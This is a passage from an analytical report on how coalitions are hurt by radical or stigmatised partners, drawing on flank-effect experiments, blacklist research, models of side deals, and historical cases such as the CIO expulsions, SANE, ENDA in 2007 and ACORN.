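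Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Support for climate policies rose too, but not among the people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, they moved slightly against the policies, though this result was not statistically significant.

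The 2.6-percentage-point gain in support for Friends of the Earth probably overstates the protests' effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support for Friends of the Earth. If that link is entirely causal, greater awareness raised average support by about 0.02 points, only about a third of the total rise of 0.06.

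The COP27 climate summit, held during the same fortnight, may explain some of the rest. Social Change Lab answers that people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to support Friends of the Earth but no more likely to support climate policy in general, as one would expect from a contrast effect. That is a fair argument, but it does not rule out other explanations. People who followed the news more closely that week could have heard more about both organizations. Being asked about both in the same survey may also have led people to compare them when they otherwise would not have.

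There were also signs of polarization. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with weaker support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with stronger support among those who identified strongly with it. The pattern was clear for overall levels of awareness but not for changes during the protests. If this pattern holds, a disruptive partner is a greater risk to a coalition that needs votes from skeptical districts than to one trying to motivate its own supporters.

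### Companies and regulators

Moderates can also gain without becoming more popular with the public, when someone in power wants pressure from radicals to stop. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) describes how the Rainforest Action Network organized protests and a boycott against the office supplier Staples over deforestation in Indonesia. Staples responded by cooperating with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate organization that it considered an acceptable negotiating partner.

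Grandy and Hiatt's own study concerns hydroelectric power in the United States, where companies need a government license. Environmentalists, anglers and hunters opposed new plants between 1987 and 2019. Some protested, while others lobbied or filed formal objections. The combination of radical and moderate tactics hurt the companies when regulators had a lot of freedom to interpret and apply the law, but helped them when regulators had little.

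They argue that an official who is free to decide also has to answer for the decision. Protests threaten the agency's reputation, and a formal objection from a moderate group gives it a reasonable way to respond. An official whose instructions leave no choice can blame the legislators who wrote them, and so has less reason to give way.

The study uses licensing records rather than an experiment, and protesters may choose their targets partly by how much freedom the regulator has. Still, it suggests why studies looking for one general answer have found such mixed results. Whether two groups help or hinder each other could depend on which agency they are trying to influence.

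### What contrast means for an alliance

If moderates gain because they look different from the radicals, an alliance that makes them look alike could cancel the gain. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might do better by dissociating themselves from the radicals, and that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two groups are really one. Their experiments tested neither idea, because the descriptions of the moderate groups did not mention any relationship with the radicals.

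An Austrian experiment, *They're going too far*, comes closest to testing this. It measured 1,407 adults' support for a moderate climate group, KlimaAlarm, after they read about a second group, KlimaJetzt. KlimaJetzt used either moderate or radical tactics, and KlimaAlarm either endorsed its actions or distanced itself from them. The table gives average support for KlimaAlarm in each case.

| KlimaAlarm's position | KlimaJetzt is moderate | KlimaJetzt is radical |
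|---|---|---|
| Endorses KlimaJetzt's actions | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| Distances itself from them | 3.72 | 4.60 |

Radical tactics by KlimaJetzt raised support for KlimaAlarm by 0.48 standard deviations if KlimaAlarm had distanced itself from them, and by a statistically insignificant 0.07 if it had endorsed them. Endorsement removed the benefit, but it did not leave KlimaAlarm worse off than when it endorsed a moderate group. The experiment did not test what happens when KlimaAlarm says nothing, as many real allies do.

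In the same study, when KlimaJetzt was moderate, people rated KlimaAlarm as less warm if it distanced itself from KlimaJetzt than if it endorsed the group. Criticizing someone who has done nothing wrong apparently looks unkind. A coalition member could also look unkind if it drops a partner because opponents dislike that partner, while its own supporters see no harm in it.

The fracking experiment points weakly in another direction. In its story, the two groups had once been one organization and had split over tactics, while the catering story mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the moderates gained less in the fracking case. The country and the issue also differed, so the comparison proves little, but a split may remind people of the groups' connection as well as their separation. Dasch and colleagues add that scholars disagree about whether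 moderates and radicals help each other more when they keep apart or work closely together.

Sharing a letterhead with a radical group probably falls somewhere between staying silent about its tactics and endorsing them. If the nurses' union and Open Wards sign the same letter about staffing, the union has endorsed the letter but not the chaining of the hospital doors. Whether readers see that difference is unknown, because none of these experiments used a letter signed by two groups. The union could also condemn the chaining and remain in the coalition. The Austrian result supports criticizing a partner's actions, which is a much smaller step than ending the alliance.

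Contrast adds a term to the rule for staying or leaving. Let g be what the patients' charity gains if the public sees it as separate from a radical partner. Assume that it gets g only by leaving. It should then stay while

v + d > p × c + m + g

In the starting position, the left side was 13 and the right side was 12 without g, so the charity would leave if g were above 1. If a public statement against the chains were enough to earn g, the charity could benefit from contrast and keep the alliance, and g would drop out of the comparison. The charity also doesn't need an alliance to benefit from contrast, since it might gain from the behavior of radicals it has never met.

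Radicals may look worse beside a moderate group, as in the fracking experiment, and a partner that publicly condemns them sharpens the contrast. In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled the relationship as a game in which moderates first decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the authorities then decide whether to make concessions. Any concessions go only to the moderates if they have distanced themselves, and otherwise benefit the whole movement.

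In Gupta's model, if the authorities refuse to make a deal, the outcome depends on how strong they are. Strong authorities can repress the whole movement, whether or not it is united. When the authorities are weak, a united movement wins as a whole, but in a divided movement the radicals gain at the moderates' expense. Separating from the radicals therefore suits moderates who expect a deal, but it is a poor choice for those who expect a refusal that the government is too weak to enforce.

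Many catastrophic-risk groups are more radical in their aims than in their tactics. A group can demand that the development of advanced AI stop, for example, and pursue that aim through reports and lobbying. If the results of Simpson and colleagues carry over from animal rights and climate change, such a demand should have little effect on public support for the group's allies. Violence, such as the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could have a larger effect if the public blamed a group for it.

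### Public opinion and coalition behavior

Most of these studies measure what members of the public think of separate groups, not what happens inside a formal coalition. If participants rate KlimaAlarm half a point higher, for example, that does not show how its board or funders would react.

Some of the evidence is a little more relevant to the pressures on a coalition. Haines studied donors, who can force an organization to change course, and Grandy and Hiatt studied regulators' decisions. Neither tracked how allies treated each other. To test the effect on a coalition, researchers would need to know its members before a partner turned radical or came under attack, and then follow contributions, joint statements and resignations. They would also need similar coalitions without such a partner for comparison.

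The experiments also test only a narrow kind of partner liability. The radicals in them block roads, break things or hurt people, and a reader can see at once that the moderates do not. An unpopular source of money is harder to see and easier to suspect in other groups. If the billionaire behind Open Wards also pays for staff at the patients' charity, the story about him gives reporters a reason to look at the charity's accounts and does not make the charity look better by comparison.

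Coalition members act on how they expect the public to react, and those expectations can be wrong. Grandy and Hiatt trace the idea of a negative flank effect to moderate activists who feared a backlash, and they count only a few notable studies that support it. In one, the British media treated moderate and radical animal rights activists as much the same, and the activists became far less effective. A union president who remembers a case like that may cut ties with a radical partner after the first hostile headline, before anyone checks whether the union's members noticed it.

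## How do opponents make one member a problem for the rest?

A union president who cuts ties that quickly has done what the opponents wanted. The hospital owners in the staffing campaign only have to convince the other three organizations that an alliance with Open Wards does them more harm than good, rather than persuade voters that wards have enough nurses.

### The sequence of an attack

Opponents start with the member that the other members' supporters know least or like least. The nurses' union would be a poor first target for the owners, because people like nurses. An obscure group is a convenient target because the accusation may be the first thing most people hear about it.

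Research on companies suggests that a good reputation protects a partner. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) compared how US politicians handled campaign contributions from 203 companies that activists boycotted between 1990 and 2007 with how they handled contributions from 203 similar companies that were not boycotted. In the quarter after a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the boycotted companies' money. The paper attributes this to "associative risk", the damage that politicians expect from a visible link to a company in disrepute. Refunds rose by about 2.9% for companies missing from *Fortune*'s list of the most admired firms, but did not rise significantly for companies on the list.

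Opponents then publicize the target's funding or past statements. The owners might give reporters a list of the billionaire's grants, or an old speech in which the founder of Open Wards called private hospitals a crime. Repeated coverage seems to matter. Refunds rose by about 3.4% when a boycott appeared in more than one newspaper article, but did not change significantly when it appeared in only one. About 70% of the boycotts never got a second article, so many such attacks probably fail for lack of attention.

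Some stories spread fast, however. American Sunlight Project's *Report on Campus Protests Funding* describes how a story about campus protest funding moved from anonymous message boards to mainstream media and then to politicians in about a month. The people who spread it exaggerated real funding relationships into direct links that did not exist.

Once the story is public, the opponents ask the target's allies whether they stand by the target. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Goldman Sachs for allegedly deceiving investors, the press listed politicians who had received the bank's money, and their rivals challenged them to return it. Such demands make it hard for allies to stay out of the argument. If the patients' charity defends Open Wards, it risks its own credibility, and if it says nothing, reporters can present its silence as approval.

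The last step is to offer relief to those who leave. In the early 1950s, the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which was investigating communism in Hollywood, let witnesses clear themselves by naming other people. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) found that accused actors who cooperated lost less work than those who did not, and that their loss was no longer statistically significant after a year.

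The hearings also produced 324 names, because people had to accuse somebody else to get relief themselves. A coalition member that leaves also makes an accusation, though a milder one. If the charity resigns over "concerns about Open Wards' funding", the owners can quote its letter the next morning when they talk to the nurses' union.

### How stigma passes between associates

The sociologist Erving Goffman described the general process in *Stigma and Social Identity*, the first chapter of his 1963 book *Stigma*. He used the term "courtesy stigma" for the discredit people acquire from their connection to a stigmatized person, as the loyal spouse of a mental patient does. One of his examples is a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose father had been in prison. She wrote that her classmates' mothers had told them to avoid her because being seen with her would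 hurt their reputations.

Goffman thought that stigma spreads from a stigmatized person to their associates, weakening as it spreads, and that this gives people a reason to avoid or end relationships with the stigmatized. He also noticed that loyalty can irritate others, because someone who willingly carries a burden that isn't theirs can "confront everyone else with too much morality". His examples are mostly relatives and friends, though, and relatives can't resign from a family the way a charity can resign from a coalition.

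Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao measured courtesy stigma, or stigma by association, among Hollywood artists during the anti-communist blacklist, which excluded about 300 people from work (summarized in Stanford GSB, 2010). Artists who were not on the list were 13% less likely to find work if they had previously worked with someone who was. The penalty applied even if they had worked together before the list existed. Actors who had worked with a writer whom the studios later blacklisted were 20% less likely to find work.

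The penalty was 16% for artists who had appeared in one of the year's ten biggest hits, 10% for similar artists in less successful films, and 9% for Oscar winners. A coalition's best-known member may therefore be more exposed than a minor one, unless it has prestige comparable to an Oscar winner's.

Tan and Wang found little sign of this contagion. They compared 130 accused actors with similar actors who had appeared alongside them before 1950. The accused lost about one film or television title a year relative to these costars. The gap was about twice as wide for costars who had worked with an accused actor several times, and about as wide in proportion once Tan and Wang allowed for how much these busier costars worked. If stigma had spread, the gap should have been narrowest for this group, because they would have lost work too.

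The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and Wang studied what happened to the accused, and checked the costars mainly to see whether they were a fair comparison group. Their check covered actors who had worked with accused actors, while Pontikes and her colleagues found their largest effect among actors who had worked with blacklisted writers. Some contagion probably occurred, but 13% is not a reliable estimate of what a coalition member would lose.

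Tan and Wang's evidence indicates that audiences were not the ones who dropped the accused, which is more useful for understanding coalitions. *Red Channels*, a 1950 pamphlet, named 151 alleged communists and sympathizers in broadcasting. Among films released within six weeks of its publication, too soon for studios to recast them, those involving people named in the pamphlet earned no less at the box office. In a Gallup survey for film producers, 85% of moviegoers could not identify a single uncooperative witness.

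Fear among the people who paid for productions was enough to exclude listed people. Martin Gang, a lawyer of the period, explained that organizations had threatened to picket theaters showing films with listed people. Banks then refused to finance such films, and the studios could not make films without loans. The losses were almost entirely in television, where sponsors wanted performers whom no group of customers would object to. Under the rule for staying or leaving, the sponsors acted as if p, the chance that an attack would reach their customers, were high when it was close to zero.

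Associates may also carry the stigma longer. Negro and colleagues found, in *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* (2021), that as the blacklist lost its force, former coworkers of blacklisted artists came to face a larger penalty than the artists did. They argue that employers corrected for the prejudice they knew they had against the artists, but did not notice the one they still had against associates. The finding makes it conceivable that Open Wards would recover its reputation before its allies did.

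### What an unpopular backer does to support

Several experiments have tested whether people think less of a policy or a group because of who supports it. The University of Vienna's *George Soros* describes one by Hamrak and colleagues, who asked 2,300 Hungarians about nine policies and attached an endorsement from Soros to one at random. Hungary's government had long attacked Soros, a Hungarian-American billionaire. The endorsement reduced support by about 2.6% among people who favored the government and raised it among those who opposed it.

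A name can therefore help with one audience and hurt with another. Average public opinion of the billionaire behind Open Wards would be a poor measure of the harm he does. If the nurses' members admire him and the doctors' members detest him, the owners will take the story to the doctors.

Suspicion of foreign money can hurt a group even among people who share its cause. In an experiment described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Americans and Canadians thought worse of a fictional climate protest group when they read that it might have had help from a foreign power. The country made no difference, even when it was Norway, and environmentalists thought worse of the group too.

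Other researchers found weaker effects. *Foreign Agents?* reports a survey experiment in which about 2,600 Israelis considered foreign-funded organizations slightly more threatening than locally funded ones but were no more willing to restrict them. Whether an organization was on their own political side mattered much more. The Loop's *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration* reports that among about 5,200 people in Türkiye, Hungary and Slovakia in 2026, support for new restrictions did not rise significantly when the restrictions applied only to foreign-funded groups.

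The climate story mentioned possible interference by a foreign state, which is more alarming than an ordinary grant from abroad. The Israeli result also suggests that money does the most damage when people see it as a sign of whose side a group is on.

All these experiments test the link between a backer and the group or policy it supports. None tests whether blame spreads further, from Open Wards to the patients' charity, where Goffman would expect a weaker effect. McDonnell and Werner come closer, because they observed politicians breaking a tie under pressure, but returning a check is easier than leaving an alliance. If readers barely blame Open Wards for its donor, they are unlikely to blame the charity much, though the charity's board may still fear that they will.

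### Isolating radicals and rewarding realists

An attack makes it harder to stay in a coalition. Opponents can also make leaving more attractive, and in 1991 Ronald Duchin, of the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, explained to the US National Cattlemen's Association how to do both. He divided activists into four types: radicals, who want to change the whole system; opportunists, who want attention or advancement; idealists, who act from moral conviction; and realists, who will accept a compromise.

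Duchin advised industries to isolate the radicals and negotiate with the realists. He thought idealists needed what he called education, and might become realists if they came to believe that their position would hurt someone else. Opportunists, in his view, would settle for a partial victory they could claim as their own. He expected the radicals to lose public support without the credibility that idealists and realists lent them.

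Duchin was selling his firm's services and offered no test of his theory, though it fits Staples's choice of the Environmental Defense Fund as a negotiating partner. But which type a group falls into depends partly on what the industry wants. Open Wards might lobby as politely as the doctors do and still count as radical, because it alone would reject the compromise the hospital owners prefer.

Opponents can reward a realist with a side deal, which gives one coalition member what it wants in return for dropping the others' demands. The owners could offer the nurses' union a limit on compulsory overtime if it stops supporting the staffing law. This can work without anyone embarrassing Open Wards.

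A union that cares only about its own gains should accept when

s − d > P × b

where s is the value of the deal to the union, d is again the cost of being seen to desert, P is the probability that the full law passes if the union stays, and b is what the full law is worth to the union. Suppose the law is worth 30 and has a 50% chance of passing, so staying is worth 15. If d is 3, an overtime limit worth 20 is better, because 20 − 3 = 17.

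The owners gain as well. Suppose the law would cost them 100 and the overtime limit costs them 15. With the union in the coalition, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so they expect to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50. If they concede the overtime limit and the union's exit cuts that chance to 10%, they expect to lose 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25. The patients' charity and Open Wards lose, because their law is now less likely to pass.

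After an attack, opponents can get such a deal with a smaller offer. Without the attack, the overtime limit in the example has to be worth more than 18 for the union to accept it. If the story about the billionaire cuts the law's chances to 40%, staying is worth only 12 to the union, and it will accept an offer worth more than 15. The same reasoning would apply to an offer of protections for children in exchange for preemption of state AI laws.

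A coalition member can accept a side deal on principle, as a letter to High Country News argued in the early 1990s about a quarrel among environmental groups in the Pacific Northwest. National organizations such as the Sierra Club work on many issues, and Congress will stop dealing with them if they never compromise. A local group that exists to save one watershed has no later negotiations to protect. Coalitions that include both kinds of group are therefore vulnerable to side deals even when every member is sincere.

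### Why funding is harder to answer than tactics

If members of Open Wards chain themselves to hospital doors, they can stop at any time, but the group cannot undo a grant it received in 2022. It has probably spent the money on salaries, and repaying it would not remove the grant from the record.

Old ties count against people in much of the evidence. Hollywood artists suffered for collaborations that had been harmless at the time. In the North American experiment, people reacted the same way to foreign help whether it came before or after the protests began.

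Funding also connects groups that have never worked together. The chains implicate only Open Wards and whoever defends their use, but anyone with access to the billionaire's grant records can list every organization he has paid. If the patients' charity is on that list, it will stay there even if it leaves the coalition. Past statements can be only partly undone, because the founder can retract a speech but people can still quote it.

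Changing tactics does not guarantee relief either. McDonnell and Werner found no evidence that politicians were more forgiving of companies that gave in to a boycott's demands, though they had expected this. If anything, refunds rose more for those companies, perhaps because conceding seems to confirm the complaint. Refunds did not rise significantly for companies that publicized their good works instead. But the companies chose their own responses, so the comparison does not prove that good publicity protected them.

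### When is scrutiny of funders fair?

Opponents can reply that the public has a right to know who pays for advocacy, and they are often right. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how the company secretly wrote material that appeared under the names of the International Advertising Association and the academic J. J. Boddewyn. Boddewyn did not disclose his connection with the tobacco industry in the association's 1983 and 1986 reports.

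Health campaigners deliberately expose such links. In *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking*, a review of published research, the most common counterstrategy was exposing the industry's conduct and false claims, which appeared in 22 papers (73%). Some of these campaigns revealed the industry's ties to front groups. A coalition that praises this work cannot object in principle to scrutiny of its own donors.

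Voters also use the information. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which a party's endorsement influenced its supporters less when they learned that donors or lobbyists might be behind it. Research published by the UC Center Sacramento found that people usually treat unknown interest groups as credible, and that a name such as "Citizens for Safety" can deceive them.

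Disclosure becomes guilt by association when it asks people to infer more than the facts support. Four questions help to tell them apart.

- Did the money go to the group under discussion? A payment with a date and an amount is evidence. Capital Research Center's *Open Society, Closed Eyes*, an attack on Soros's grantmaking, has a category for groups that are "associates" of terrorist and pro-terrorism groups. A reader needs to know what each of those associations consisted of before drawing any conclusion from it.
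- Could the funder have shaped the work, or profit from it? British American Tobacco did both. A donor who shares a group's opinions and has no say in its reports is a much weaker reason for doubt.
- Would the critics apply the same standard to their own side? If the hospital owners pay for a group called Patients First and keep quiet about it, their objection to hidden money is not sincere, although what they reveal about Open Wards may still be true.
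- What do the critics want people to do with the information? Asking Open Wards to publish its donors is a request for disclosure. Asking the doctors' association to break with Open Wards, when the association has never taken the billionaire's money, is an attempt to punish a connection.

A legal duty to disclose can fail the last of these tests. Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law, which CIVICUS calls a dangerous blueprint, covers organizations that receive foreign money and engage in loosely defined political activity. They must register as foreign agents and put that label on everything they publish. The label discloses the foreign money, but it also presents the organization as working for someone else.

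Suppose the billionaire owns an agency that supplies temporary nurses, and would profit if hospitals had to hire more of them. Reporters should publish that, and Open Wards should have disclosed it. Legislators would have good reason to recheck any figures from Open Wards, but no new reason to doubt the nurses' own records of how many patients each looks after on a night shift.

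## What happened when coalitions dropped a partner?

Dropping a partner may harm a group without reducing the attacks on it. Five American cases suggest that this is common. But all five are well known, which may make dropping a partner look worse than it is, because historians would have little to write about when a coalition quietly dropped an embarrassing member and had no further trouble.

### The CIO expels eleven unions, 1949–50

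The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) was a federation of unions that broke with the older American Federation of Labor (AFL) in the 1930s to organize industrial workers. Communists did much of its early organizing. Its founder, John L. Lewis, was fairly conservative but hired many of them because they were good at the work, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money (2019). Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin, in *Left Out*, note that anti-Communist writers classed 18 of 38 CIO unions as left-wing or Communist-dominated in 1946.

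Employers, congressional committees, Catholic activists and rival unions all attacked the left-led unions. The most effective attack used a clause in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that required union officers to swear that they were not Communists. A union whose officers refused lost the help of the National Labor Relations Board, which runs the elections in which workers choose a union, and could not appear on the ballot when a rival tried to take over its members. Rivals raided the United Electrical Workers (UE), the largest left-led union, more than 500 times between 1947 and 1949, according to Kannenberg's *CIO Anticommunist Drive*. Some of the raiders were other CIO unions.

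Philip Murray, the CIO's president, had resisted a purge for years because he did not want to split the labor movement, Ellen Schrecker writes in a chapter of Cherny, Issel and Taylor's *American Labor and the Cold War* (2004). He gave way after left-led unions supported Henry Wallace's third-party presidential campaign in 1948 while the CIO backed Harry Truman. In May 1949 he told 12 unions to follow the CIO's anti-Communist policy or face expulsion, according to Case Western Reserve University's *CIO (PURGE) CONVENTION*.

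The UE stopped paying its dues and demanded an end to the raids. That November the CIO convention expelled it along with the small Farm Equipment Workers. The delegates also barred Communists from national office and gave the executive board the power to expel whole unions. Ten more unions then faced charges. The furniture workers satisfied the CIO by changing their leadership, and the board expelled the other nine. The eleven expelled unions had about a million members, roughly a fifth of the CIO.

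The hearings were a poor way to establish what the unions had done. Schrecker describes the evidence as testimony by former Communists, along with union statements that resembled the party's positions, almost all on foreign policy. The accused could not call witnesses until the fur workers took the matter to court.

The expulsions did not end the attacks. AFL and CIO unions went on raiding the expelled unions, and several of those collapsed. The unions that stayed in the CIO never won the repeal of Taft-Hartley, and six more states passed laws against compulsory union membership during the 1950s. In 1957 the merged AFL-CIO expelled the Teamsters and two other unions over corruption, but Congress passed another law restricting unions in 1959. By then the main charge against unions was corruption rather than Communism. The earlier expulsions may have answered the charge of Communism without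 changing the minds of people who wanted weaker unions.

The CIO lost organizers who had reached workers other unions neglected. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, Local 22 of the tobacco workers' union had organized Black women at the R.J. Reynolds factories, and its voter drives helped elect a Black alderman in 1947. But after a strike, a congressional investigation and the company's decision to mechanize its members' jobs, the local had stopped functioning by the time the CIO expelled its parent union in 1950. The expulsion cannot have caused the local's collapse, though it made recovery less likely.

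Some other claims about the damage are too strong. Kannenberg presents Operation Dixie, the CIO's failed campaign to organize the South, as an attempt to show strength after the purge. But the campaign began in 1946, before the purge, and according to Schrecker it folded within six months. Unions represented 35% of nonfarm workers in 1946 and about 20% of the workforce by 1980, but Schrecker warns against blaming the purge for the effects of economic change.

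The best defense of the expulsions is that the CIO would have quarreled with the Communists even without outside pressure. C. Wright Mills, a radical sociologist, wrote in 1948 that American Communists changed their positions to suit the rulers of the Soviet Union rather than American workers. The Communists' support for Wallace could also have helped elect a Republican, and a federation may reasonably expel members who work against its candidate. The historian Robert Zieger, whom Kannenberg cites, accepts that the expulsions did damage but considers them necessary.

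According to Kannenberg, most historians now think the infighting badly hurt the labor movement. This is compatible with Zieger's view of the Communist leaders, because the CIO could have been right to oppose them and still wrong to expel a million members, most of whom were not Communists.

### SANE and Senator Dodd, 1960

The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, campaigned against nuclear weapons tests. It grew out of a 1957 meeting of pacifists and antinuclear activists led by Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review*, as Scott recounts in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)* (2024). It grew quickly because many Americans feared that fallout caused cancer.

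In May 1960, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut charged that Communists had infiltrated SANE. Dodd was a senior member of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated subversion. His main example was Henry Abrams, who had organized a large SANE rally at Madison Square Garden that month. Abrams refused to say whether he had ever been a Communist, and Cousins dismissed him.

SANE's leaders then barred Communists from membership. The chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate and the group's best-known scientific supporter, resigned as a sponsor, and Robert Gilmore, a leading New York pacifist, resigned from the board. The Harvard Crimson reported that in November the national committee ended the charters of its New York groups and set up new neighborhood committees in their place.

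In March 1961, four months after SANE closed the New York groups, the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland, renewed the charges. SANE's political director, Sanford Gottlieb, replied that the organization had already cleared up the situation. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, thought the subcommittee wanted to discredit the whole peace movement by associating it with Communism. If he was right, no purge would have satisfied the senators, because their real objection was to the campaign for a test ban.

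SANE survived and kept its access to people in power. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev before the two governments agreed on a partial test ban in 1963. Kennedy might have been less willing to use him if SANE had defended Abrams, though nobody can know. The treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so its supporters had good reason to worry about what senators thought.

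The membership rule can also be defended on principle. Cousins said it excluded anyone who was not free to criticize other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. A group that wanted both superpowers to stop testing would lose credibility if some of its organizers could condemn only American bombs. But Abrams lost his position for refusing to answer a question about his politics. Cousins could have applied the same standard by asking what Abrams had said about Soviet tests.

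SANE's losses are harder to measure. An EBSCO encyclopedia article describes Cousins's response to Dodd as confused and as a setback to the group's early success, but it attributes much of the later fall in membership to the 1963 treaty, which calmed fears about fallout. Cousins resigned later in the decade amid disagreements about the Vietnam War, not because of Dodd's charges. The clearest losses from 1960 are the New York groups and the people who left in protest.

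### ENDA without gender identity, 2007

In the next case, a coalition dropped a group of people by cutting their protections from a bill. The Employment Non-Discrimination Act (ENDA) would have stopped most employers from discriminating against gay, lesbian and bisexual workers. Members of Congress had introduced versions since 1974, and one came within one vote of passing the Senate in 1996, according to Baptist News Global. In 2007 the sponsors added gender identity for the first time, which would have extended the protections to transgender workers.

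The sponsors expected part of the attack. In late September, Representative Barney Frank, the openly gay Democrat who led the effort, told advocates that the House would not pass the bill with gender identity in it. *Legislative Bargain Frays Some in LGBT Community* (Women's eNews, 2007) reports that he also thought a vote on transgender protections so soon before an election would hurt Democrats in vulnerable districts. He replaced the bill with one that covered only sexual orientation.

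Most LGBT organizations opposed dropping gender identity from the bill. They formed a coalition, United ENDA, to restore it, and more than 280 groups joined within about two weeks, according to *Trans-Less ENDA Passes House Committee* (Keen, 2007). The main exception was the Human Rights Campaign, the largest LGBT organization, which supported the narrower bill when it reached the floor. Donna Rose, the only openly transgender member of its board, resigned. The NAACP, the National Education Association and the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights also backed the narrower bill, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2007).

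Lambda Legal, a member of United ENDA, argued that gay workers needed the missing words too. Without them, an employer could fire a gay man for seeming effeminate and claim to have no objection to gay men. This argument gave gay members a selfish reason to keep their transgender allies, which may have persuaded some of them more than loyalty did.

The campaign delayed the bill but did not change it. It passed in committee by 27 votes to 21, and most of the four Democrats who voted no objected to the omission of gender identity. The full House passed it on 7 November by 235 votes to 184. The Windy City Times (2007) reported that Republicans had tried to stop even the narrower version that day by moving to send it back to committee, which Frank said would kill it for the session. President Bush's advisers threatened a veto, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

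Frank had predicted a majority of 15 or 20 for the narrow bill, according to The Advocate (2007), but it passed by 51. That error does not prove he was wrong about the wider bill. If 26 of those who voted for the narrow bill had opposed the wider one because it covered gender identity, it would have lost by 209 to 210. A few Democrats who opposed the narrow bill would presumably have voted for the wider one. Representative Tammy Baldwin proposed an amendment to restore gender identity but withdrew it without a vote, so there was no roll call on including it.

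Supporters of the narrow bill reasonably argued that civil rights laws had usually advanced in steps, and that it seemed unfair to leave millions of gay workers unprotected until Congress was ready to protect everyone. New York State, for example, banned discrimination against gay workers in 2002 and added gender identity to the law in 2019, which also shows that the people left out can wait many years for the second step.

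The argument was weaker in 2007 because the bill had little chance of becoming law that year. The coalition accepted a public quarrel among its members for a vote that supporters hoped would make the bill easier to pass under a friendlier president.

The sponsors later reversed the decision, and from 2009 their bills included gender identity. The Senate passed one by 64 votes to 32 in 2013, but the House did not take it up. The House passed a broader bill, the Equality Act, in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither version. Protection at work came instead from the Supreme Court, which held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that existing law already covered both gay and transgender employees.

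In 2013 an inclusive bill won a Senate majority, six years after Frank had judged that one could not pass the House. Public opinion and the membership of Congress had changed a great deal by then, so the vote does not show that an inclusive bill would have passed in 2007. United ENDA probably deserves some credit for making a narrow bill unacceptable to the movement.

### ACORN loses its allies, 2009

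The Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN) organized low- and moderate-income families, ran housing programs and registered voters. Republicans had accused it of voter registration fraud for years. In July 2009, Republican staff on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published a report titled *Is ACORN Intentionally Structured As a Criminal Enterprise?* That September, conservative activists released the hidden-camera videos of ACORN employees that destroyed the group. In one, a worker appeared to advise a supposed prostitute on how to cheat on her taxes and mortgage application, according to The Washington Times (2009).

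ACORN's allies left within days. The Senate voted 83 to 7 to deny it housing funds, with most Democrats in favor, and the House soon passed a wider ban. The Census Bureau ended a partnership with the group. The law firm Venable (2012) describes how state agencies and private donors then cut back their support too. ACORN closed its roughly 75 field offices, disbanded in March 2010 and later filed for bankruptcy.

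Federal money had made up only about 10% of ACORN's funding, according to ConsumerAffairs' *GAO Finds Little to Support Congress' Abolition of ACORN* (2011). An appeals court relied on that figure when it ruled that Congress had not unconstitutionally punished the group. The small share suggests that ACORN might have survived the loss of federal grants if its other supporters had stayed. The Hill's *ACORN gets ‘vindicated’ by GAO, but remains in decline* attributes the office closures to donors and members who stopped giving.

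Later inquiries found much less wrongdoing than the videos had implied. In December 2009, Scott Harshbarger, a former Massachusetts attorney general whom ACORN had hired to investigate, reported no pattern of illegal conduct. Prosecutors in Brooklyn and California declined to bring criminal charges over the videos, and California's attorney general found that the activists had edited them misleadingly. In June 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported no problems with seven of the eight grants it had examined, but was concerned that the eighth lacked a description of how ACORN's housing affiliate planned to use the money.

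The attacks continued and spread to ACORN's allies. In February 2010, Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform issued a second report, *Follow the Money*, whose subtitle named the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and ACORN's "political allies". Members of Congress kept adding bans on ACORN funding to spending bills for several years after the group closed. Its former allies lost a partner with about 500,000 members, although some of its local organizations reopened under new names.

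Harshbarger's report also contains the best case for leaving ACORN. According to Truthdig's *ACORN Probe Finds No Pattern of Illegality*, he found that the organization lacked basic standards of governance and accountability, and he blamed its founder, Wade Rathke, for lax oversight and overly fast growth. Rathke's brother had embezzled nearly $1 million around 2000, and senior staff had concealed the theft from most of the board until 2008. A foundation could reasonably stop funding an organization over that concealment, even without proof that anyone else had committed a crime.

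The date each ally left ACORN helps show whether it left over misconduct or for fear of publicity. The Catholic Campaign for Human Development, an antipoverty fund run by the US bishops, stopped supporting ACORN in 2008 after news of the embezzlement, which looks like an ordinary break over misconduct. If a donor knew about the theft in 2008 but kept giving until it left in September 2009, the videos better explain its departure.

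### Leaving Project 2025, 2024

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, a plan for the next Republican president. It included a book of about 900 pages and a database of potential staff for the new administration. Heritage listed more than 100 organizations on the project's advisory board, which made the plan look like the work of the whole conservative movement. Democrats used it in the 2024 campaign to warn voters about a second Trump term.

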